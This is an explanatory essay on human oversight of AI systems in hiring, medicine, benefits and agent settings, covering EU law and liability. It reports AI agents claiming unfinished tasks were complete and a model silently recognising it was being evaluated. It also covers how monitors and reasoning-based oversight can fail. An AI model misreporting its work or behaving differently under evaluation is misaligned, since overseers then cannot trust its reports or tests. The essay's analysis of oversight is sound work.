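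A deployer can at least record when an overseer cannot judge the system's output. If the screen offers only "confirm" and "override", a recruiter who cannot judge an application will probably confirm it, and the log will record agreement. Adding a "cannot tell" button would produce better evidence. If the recruiter pressed it for 90 of 600 applications, the employer would know that nobody was effectively checking the software for 15% of applicants. It could then suspend the software for that kind of application before harm occurred.

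### Substitutes for judging each case

When nobody can judge an individual output, an organisation can sometimes check the results later. A hospital may not know whether software was right to recommend sending one patient home, but it can count how many such patients return within 30 days. By then, however, some patients have come to harm. The check also works only if the outcome is known in time to be useful. To learn whether the recruiter's software predicts who will stay for five years, the employer has to wait five years, and the provider will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

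Limiting the system's use reduces the harm from errors that nobody notices. A benefits agency could let software approve straightforward claims but have caseworkers decide every possible refusal without a recommendation from the software. Some wrong approvals would cost public money, but no claimant would lose income because of an output that the caseworker could not assess.

A second reviewer helps catch slips, such as an overlooked line in a file, but two recruiters who both lack the original CV will tend to miss the same errors.

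Using a second AI as the reviewer has a similar problem if both AIs rely on the same underlying model. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* expresses the chance of establishing that an AI's work has failed as

θ₀(1 − ξκ)

Here θ₀ is the chance that the checker catches an error when it shares nothing with the AI that did the work, ξ measures how far the checker and that AI use the same underlying model, and κ is the share of AI errors that are common to both. If θ₀ is 80%, the two use the same model (ξ = 1) and half of the errors are common (κ = 0.5), the chance falls to 40%. According to the formula's source, the problem hardly arises when the checker works by fixed rules.

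### What a proof checker can confirm

Mathematicians can use a *proof checker* such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed logical rules. An AI can write a proof thousands of lines long that few people understand, and Lean can still confirm it, because checking a step does not require knowing why anyone took it. People still need to trust the checker's fairly small core and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means.

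*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* shows the limits of checking proofs by computer. The paper uses Lean to check part of its mathematics, including the proof that its legal model always has an equilibrium. Lean could not confirm that courts behave as the model assumes. The figures for particular countries depend on the author's own calibration, which a reader could dispute without finding an error in the proof.

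Mathematicians and computer scientists also want somebody to understand a proof. For this reason, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced new rules for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, authors can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problems or the area, and may be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers.

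Each STOC submission needs a video of about 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors prepare the slides with AI but require a human to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The mathematician Terence Tao has proposed a stricter test, "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", as quoted in The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*. An author could rehearse an AI-written explanation for a recording, since nobody can question a recording. An employer that asks a recruiter to explain a score should therefore also ask a follow-up question that the recruiter has not prepared for.

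Most regulated decisions have no equivalent of the proof checker, because nobody can write down exactly what a correct answer is. A hiring decision depends on a prediction of how well the applicant will do the job. Whether a claimant is too disabled to work depends on medical evidence and on a legal standard that reasonable officials apply differently. A program can check parts of such decisions, such as whether the agency calculated the payment correctly or whether an insulin dose is below a safe maximum. These checks save the overseer work, but a decision can pass all of them and still be wrong.

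### Agents that act faster than anyone can review

People may be able to judge any single action of an AI agent but not have time to judge them all. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* uses the example of an AI secretary that answers messages and schedules meetings for a professor who heads a research group, handling dozens of items an hour. At 40 an hour, it would handle 320 in an eight-hour day. Reviewing each for one minute would take more than five hours, so the professor would gain little by delegating the work. A university with 50 such agents would need about 33 full-time reviewers.

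Reviewing a sample of decisions takes less time but can miss a harmful pattern. Suppose a professor's AI secretary has a good reason, such as a full calendar, each time it declines a meeting. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, because their requests tend to come at short notice. The professor would never have chosen this, but a reviewer who checks a few refusals could miss it because each one is justified.

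Stopping an agent is also harder than it sounds. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that an automatic kill switch works only if someone has foreseen which events should trigger it, and agents often meet situations that nobody foresaw. Restoring an earlier state requires a safe state to return to, and it can't reverse an action such as sending out a confidential manuscript.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes moving much of the human judgement to before the agent acts. The professor writes a *normative agenda* that sets out what the agent should achieve, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh in unclear cases, and when it must hand a decision back. For example, the secretary might be free to decline journalists but have to ask before turning away a student. The professor later looks for patterns in what the agent did and revises the agenda. The professor still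 intervenes live in the cases that the agent hands back. The draft European standard on oversight also has a clause for situations where real-time intervention is not feasible.

This work requires a different competence from approving outputs. The professor has to anticipate how an agent could follow every instruction and still do harm, and then recognise a bad pattern in thousands of records. Few training requirements in current rules cover either skill.

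The proposal also depends on agents that reliably follow the agenda and leave readable records. The paper cites a study of working agents in which some reported a task as complete when it was not. A professor who inspected only the agents' reports would have missed those failures. The paper also describes the risk of "oversight theatre", in which an organisation keeps agendas and inspection records that change nothing. It leaves open whether a deployer could, by writing its own agenda, modify the system enough to take on a provider's duties under the AI Act.

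AI developers face the same problem with the agents they use internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the company's ability to oversee and stop agents as one of three things Anthropic now measures publicly. The AI Act does not require deployers of agents to publish such a measure.

### Tools that put a model's internal activity into words

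People who cannot judge a model's answer may still learn something from how the model arrived at it. The simplest way is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Anthropic's researchers worry that this will catch fewer problems as models become more capable, because more of the reasoning may not appear in the text (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

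Anthropic has developed tools for examining a model's internal state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pair of language models. One turns the numbers that make up a model's internal state into a short text, and the other tries to recover the numbers from that text alone. The researchers train the pair to make the recovered numbers match the originals, so the text has to carry information about the model's state.

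When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the texts produced by the method indicated that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being evaluated without saying so. Someone reading only the output would have missed this. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods, which was necessary because the training does not explicitly reward texts for being faithful or easy to interpret.

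Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's December 2026 update describes them as not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A complete explanation of how a model works is further away. Anthropic's team no longer makes that its main goal, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

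Such a text would give the recruiter a clue at best. If it mentions that an applicant is a woman, although her CV does not say so, the model has probably inferred her gender, but the recruiter still does not know whether this lowered her score. The employer could find out more by changing the details that reveal her gender and comparing the scores. The text is also one more AI output that the recruiter cannot verify and may trust too readily.

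Most deployers could not run the tool because it needs the model's internal data, which an employer using a closed model does not normally get. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released versions for some open models. For now, these tools are more useful to specialists who examine a system than to people who approve its outputs.

### Who is liable when the overseer misses an error

The AI Act puts its duties on organisations. An authority could fine the employer for assigning an incompetent recruiter, or the software company for a design that prevents oversight, but it would not fine the recruiter under those provisions. The recruiter could still lose their job. A doctor could have to answer to a professional regulator, and in serious cases overseers have faced criminal charges.

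The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. A recruiter with 40 seconds per application could easily be blamed in this way, since the log would show the recruiter's name beside every wrong rejection.

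A 2018 crash in Arizona shows how unevenly responsibility can fall. A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian while the safety operator was looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised the operator's inattention, but also the company's weak safety culture and poor supervision of its operators. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator was partly to blame, so this is not a pure example of Elish's idea, but the company had designed a job that required long periods of passive watching.

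The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it harder to shift the cost of an injury onto the overseer. It expressly treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Suppose software misses a cancer, the radiologist agrees with it, and the patient's treatment starts a year late. The patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence but must show that the software was defective and caused the harm. A single miss may not prove a defect, because even good software misses some cancers.

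The directive makes this easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link, for instance where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the hospital.

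The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data. It does not cover discrimination or a lost job opportunity alone, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on equality law, data protection law or ordinary negligence rules. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove such claims when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025. Compensation also depends on whether the company can pay. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the January 2026 insurance exclusions for generative AI leave providers with only their own capital to back their promises.

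*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes a moral rule for harm that nobody could have foreseen. Whoever set the agent's limits owes the people harmed an explanation, even after taking every reasonable precaution, but deserves blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If the agent failed to follow a reasonable agenda, the provider also owes an explanation, without reducing anyone else's responsibility. The rule places responsibility on whoever had a chance to prevent the harm rather than on whoever took the last action. It could still create a new crumple zone if an employer dictates the agent's limits and an employee signs them.

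### Whether to use a system that nobody can judge

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on technology that does not yet work well enough, organisations should wait until it does. The opposing view is that tested performance can replace human understanding. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Waiting can also harm patients, since software that no doctor can follow might find cancers that doctors miss. And human review can make results worse, as it did for most of the judges who overrode a risk score.

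How much reliance a test justifies depends on how often the system acts. If a system handles 3,000 representative cases without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. For a clinic that reads 10,000 mammograms a year, that rate would mean at most about ten serious errors a year. The 50 AI secretaries take 16,000 actions a day, so the same rate would allow up to about 16 serious errors a day.

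A test result also predicts how a system will perform in use only if the system behaves as it did in the test. This is a fair assumption for a fixed program that reads X-rays from machines and patients similar to those in the test. It is less safe for an agent, which encounters new situations and may, like Claude Opus 4.6, recognise that it is being evaluated without saying so.

Tested performance can reasonably replace case-by-case judgement when the task is narrow, the system's version stays fixed and the correct answers become known soon enough to act on. Drug trials and much medical software come close to meeting these conditions. An agent with wide powers is far from meeting them, so organisations should limit such an agent to actions they can reverse or check. If neither tests nor people can reveal a serious error before it does lasting harm, there is a strong case for not using the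 system, even with an overseer assigned.

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems as well as accuracy, so a deployer cannot rely on good test results alone. A hospital whose doctors cannot judge the software's individual outputs would still have to assign someone to oversee it. That person would probably do more good by tracking patients' outcomes, with the authority to withdraw the software, than by approving each result.
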